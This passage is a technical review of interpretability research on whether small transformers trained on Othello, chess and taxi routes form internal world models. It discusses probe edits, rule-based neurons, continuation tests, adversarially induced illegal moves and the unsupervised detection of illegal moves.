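which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. The variables are therefore not fully separable, at least along the directions that probes find. Baldwin points out that the fault may lie with either party. The network may store neighbouring squares in overlapping directions, or it may store them separately while the probe for A1 borrows from B2 because the two squares often hold the same colour.

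A single edit that changes the output does not prove that the network uses the probed variable. The probe's direction may overlap with that of another variable that the network does use, in which case adding it will change the output even if the network does not use the probed variable. Consistent results across many squares make this unlikely for the Othello board as a whole, because each edit has to produce its own set of legal moves.

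The worry that the network does not use what probes read is more serious for variables like the favourite corner. Baldwin trained another network on the biased games, and probes read the corner from it with 99% accuracy, but he could not edit the corner cleanly. When he tried, the network's top move changed, but the old favourite move stayed more probable than other legal moves. The edit also disturbed the board readings immediately.

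Changing the variable for whose turn it is worked better. Changing it after layer 1 did not affect the board readings at first, but over the next layers they shifted to a roughly colour-swapped board. The predicted moves became those of the other player, with two mistakes in Baldwin's example. This supports the idea that OthelloGPT uses a separate record of whose turn it is to help compute "mine" and "yours".

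### Testing for a second copy

An edit could fail, or work only partly, because the network has another copy of the board that the probe missed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tests for this by removing a square's probe directions and retraining the probe. The retrained probe scored only 33%, which the researchers take as confirmation that the representation is unique.

The result is suspiciously good, because even with no second copy, a new probe could have guessed from neighbouring squares, whose directions were still there. The probe's training may have failed. The test would also miss a nonlinear copy. The successful edits are better evidence against a second copy that the network uses, since an untouched copy would have shifted the network's moves back towards those for the original board.

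### Moves that settle before the board

If OthelloGPT always worked out the board before the legal moves, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer at which the probe reads all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's output step directly to each layer's activation, skipping the later layers, and found the first layer at which the most probable moves are exactly the legal ones. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves are sometimes complete in an earlier layer than the board, and this happens more often as the game goes on.

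Requiring the full board is strict, because whether a move is legal depends on only a few squares. But the pattern remained when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the board, or only a smallest set of squares that makes each move legal. They suggest that the network has simpler methods for the end of the game, when few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves. After the first layer's attention, a probe can already separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. A rule such as "empty and surrounded by the opponent's discs" could then often find a legal move without the rest of the board.

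The network still uses its board state late in the game. On 1,000 positions after move 30, editing that state left an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. The shortcuts and the board state probably both contribute, with early layers producing a quick estimate that later layers refine. The probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network needs an exact board less by then or relies on shortcuts because it fails to compute one.

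### A bag of heuristics

Another objection, the "bag of heuristics" account, is that OthelloGPT computes the board using a large collection of local rules that are usually right, rather than a general procedure for flipping discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes one such rule, which earlier work found in neuron 421 of layer 1. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

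This is often correct, because a disc on A4 flips the discs on B4 and C4 if they are mine and D4 is yours. But the rule doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4. If B4 was already yours, nothing flips along that line and C4 may still be mine, so other neurons have to correct the mistake.

To look for more rules, the paper fitted a small decision tree to each neuron that predicts its activity from the board contents, the latest move and the latest flips. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Like neuron 1393, many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a particular move legal.

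To test what the neurons do, the researchers switched off those for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. They then compared positions where that pattern was present with positions where H3 was legal through a different line. The move's probability fell by 0.057 in the first group and 0.031 in the second. It dropped below 1% of its former value in only 5.8% of positions in the first group and 1.5% in the second. The neurons do what their trees describe, but other parts of the network support the same moves.

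These findings are consistent with the network representing the board in its activations. The rules in layers 5 and 6 take the contents of squares as their input, and trees built on the probe's readings worked about as well as trees built on the true board. Eight layers are too few to replay a game move by move, so applying many rules in parallel may be close to the best the network can do. The objection does count against the stronger claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello in a general form. A collection of local rules can be right on nearly all boards but wrong on unusual ones, and those errors would barely change a probe's average accuracy.

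### The same place by different routes

Editing experiments test only the next move, and *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a test can reveal very little. In Connect-4 on a grid with 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. Two boards may also differ in ways that affect legality only many moves later.

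Two tests use whole continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal after only one of them. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

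Their main example uses three transformers trained on taxi directions in Manhattan: one on shortest routes, one on shortest routes under varying traffic, and one on random walks. Linear probes on the last layer read the taxi's current intersection.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
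| Shortest, varying traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probes do well on all three networks, but the first two networks usually treat two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. The compression test is strict, because it counts a failure if even one step's probability is just above the threshold after one route and just below it after the other. But a more practical test confirms the problem. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with other legal ones, the shortest-route network's share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still completed 74% of its trips when they replaced 75% of the turns.

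Vafa and colleagues tested both Othello networks that Li and colleagues trained in 2022. The network trained on random games passed both tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The network trained on championship games usually treated openings differently even when they led to the same board, and its performance dropped sharply as soon as detours began.

Vafa and colleagues write that the two Othello networks perform similarly on legal-move and probe tests, but the 2022 figures do not fully support this. The championship network's top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the other network, and the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of its squares, compared with 1.7%. If errors were independent, a probe with 90.6% accuracy per square would get all 64 squares right on only about 0.2% of boards. The taxi networks are stronger evidence that a network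 can have good probe scores and still have an incoherent model of the world.

It is also unclear whether the championship network did worse because it trained on expert games or because it trained on too few, less than 1% as many as the other network. Karvonen suspected the amount of data, noting that linear probes and edits had worked poorly on the championship network but worked on his own chess networks, which were trained on 16 million human games. The taxi results suggest that variety matters too, since the varying-traffic network had ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network but did no better at compression.

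Davis and colleagues looked for the same property in activations. In their chess network, which learned from games between people and bots, activations were more similar for different move orders that reached the same board than for random pairs of positions. The gap was 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in early layers and more than 5 in some of the last layers. But move orders that reach the same board usually share most of their moves, so any network would show some similarity. A better test would compare these pairs with pairs whose boards differ by one piece.

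### Correct boards and illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity provide the strongest recent evidence against a causal role for probed boards. They trained 24 chess networks on six datasets with four training methods, then had an opponent play legal moves chosen to make each network reply with an illegal one. Networks trained on the large datasets predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on normal test games. But an opponent that searched directly for illegal replies succeeded in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-token prediction.

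A second opponent chose the moves that most increased the board probe's error. If a network picks its moves from the board that the probe reads, misread boards should lead to illegal replies. But against all 12 networks trained on random games, this opponent was worse at causing illegal replies than one that played random legal moves. The probe's errors seldom explained the illegal replies that did occur. In the networks trained on the three largest datasets, only 2% to 19% of those replies would have been legal on the board that the probe read.

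Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients at the last layer, one showing how to change the activation to improve the next move and the other how to change it to improve the probe's reading of the board. They found that the two gradients were almost perpendicular in every network, and concluded that the board has little or no causal role in most of these models.

The conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because all their probes read the last layer. Only the output step remains after that layer, and it uses move scores rather than the contents of squares. We would therefore expect near-perpendicular gradients there even if the middle layers had used the board to produce those scores. Baldwin's replacements in Othello likewise worked best halfway through the network, and the edits by Karvonen and by Davis and colleagues changed the moves of similar chess networks. The illegal replies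 do show, as edits cannot, that a network can hold a mostly correct board and still choose an illegal move, so an accurate reading of the state does not guarantee good behaviour.

This weakness can be harder to see when games start with familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity trained one network on 16 million human games. The direct search tricked it in about 39% of games that began with moves from its training data, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

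### Do activations encode the rules?

A model of Othello needs rules for how the board changes as well as the board itself. A legal move must fill an empty square, enclose a line of the opponent's discs and be made by the player whose turn it is. Cao and colleagues looked for signs of these rules in OthelloGPT's activations after illegal moves, which they grouped by the condition violated.

They took positions from 800 games and replaced the next move with an illegal one from each class, so that the examples differed only in their last token. Linear probes then read the activation at that token after layer 5. A probe that distinguished legal from illegal moves was 89% accurate on new games. A probe that also identified the class was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

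The probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 score of 0.64. This is odd because they are the easiest violation to detect from the list of moves. OthelloGPT's training games contained no illegal moves, so training gave it no reason to develop a signal for them. The probe may instead rely on flipped discs. A legal move always flips at least one disc, and the network encodes flips square by square, so a linear probe could add up the flips and classify a move as illegal when there are none.

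In another experiment, which bears more directly on how the board changes, they compared a legal move that flips exactly one disc with a legal move that leaves that disc alone, in 1,000 positions. The board probe's score for who owns the disc differed by 14 between the two moves, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The activations clearly reflect the result of the flipping rule in these cases, whether the network computes it by a general procedure or by many local ones.

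Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without any labels. They measured how far the activation $z_t$ moves at each turn:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

Steps tend to be shorter than usual around an illegal move. The detector compares each step with the average for that move number in legal games, then compares the four steps starting at the move in question with the four before it. It therefore can't classify a move until three more have been played.

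The signal is weak. A randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time (an AUROC of 0.68), compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 76% for moves that enclose nothing and 60% for occupied squares. Measuring the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to 75%, but this was the best result from eight autoencoders, so it may overstate how well the method works. At the threshold that best balances misses and false alarms, the original detector catches about two thirds of illegal moves and wrongly flags about a third of legal ones.

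These results are correlations. Cao and colleagues leave open whether pushing the activations towards one kind of violation would make OthelloGPT commit it.
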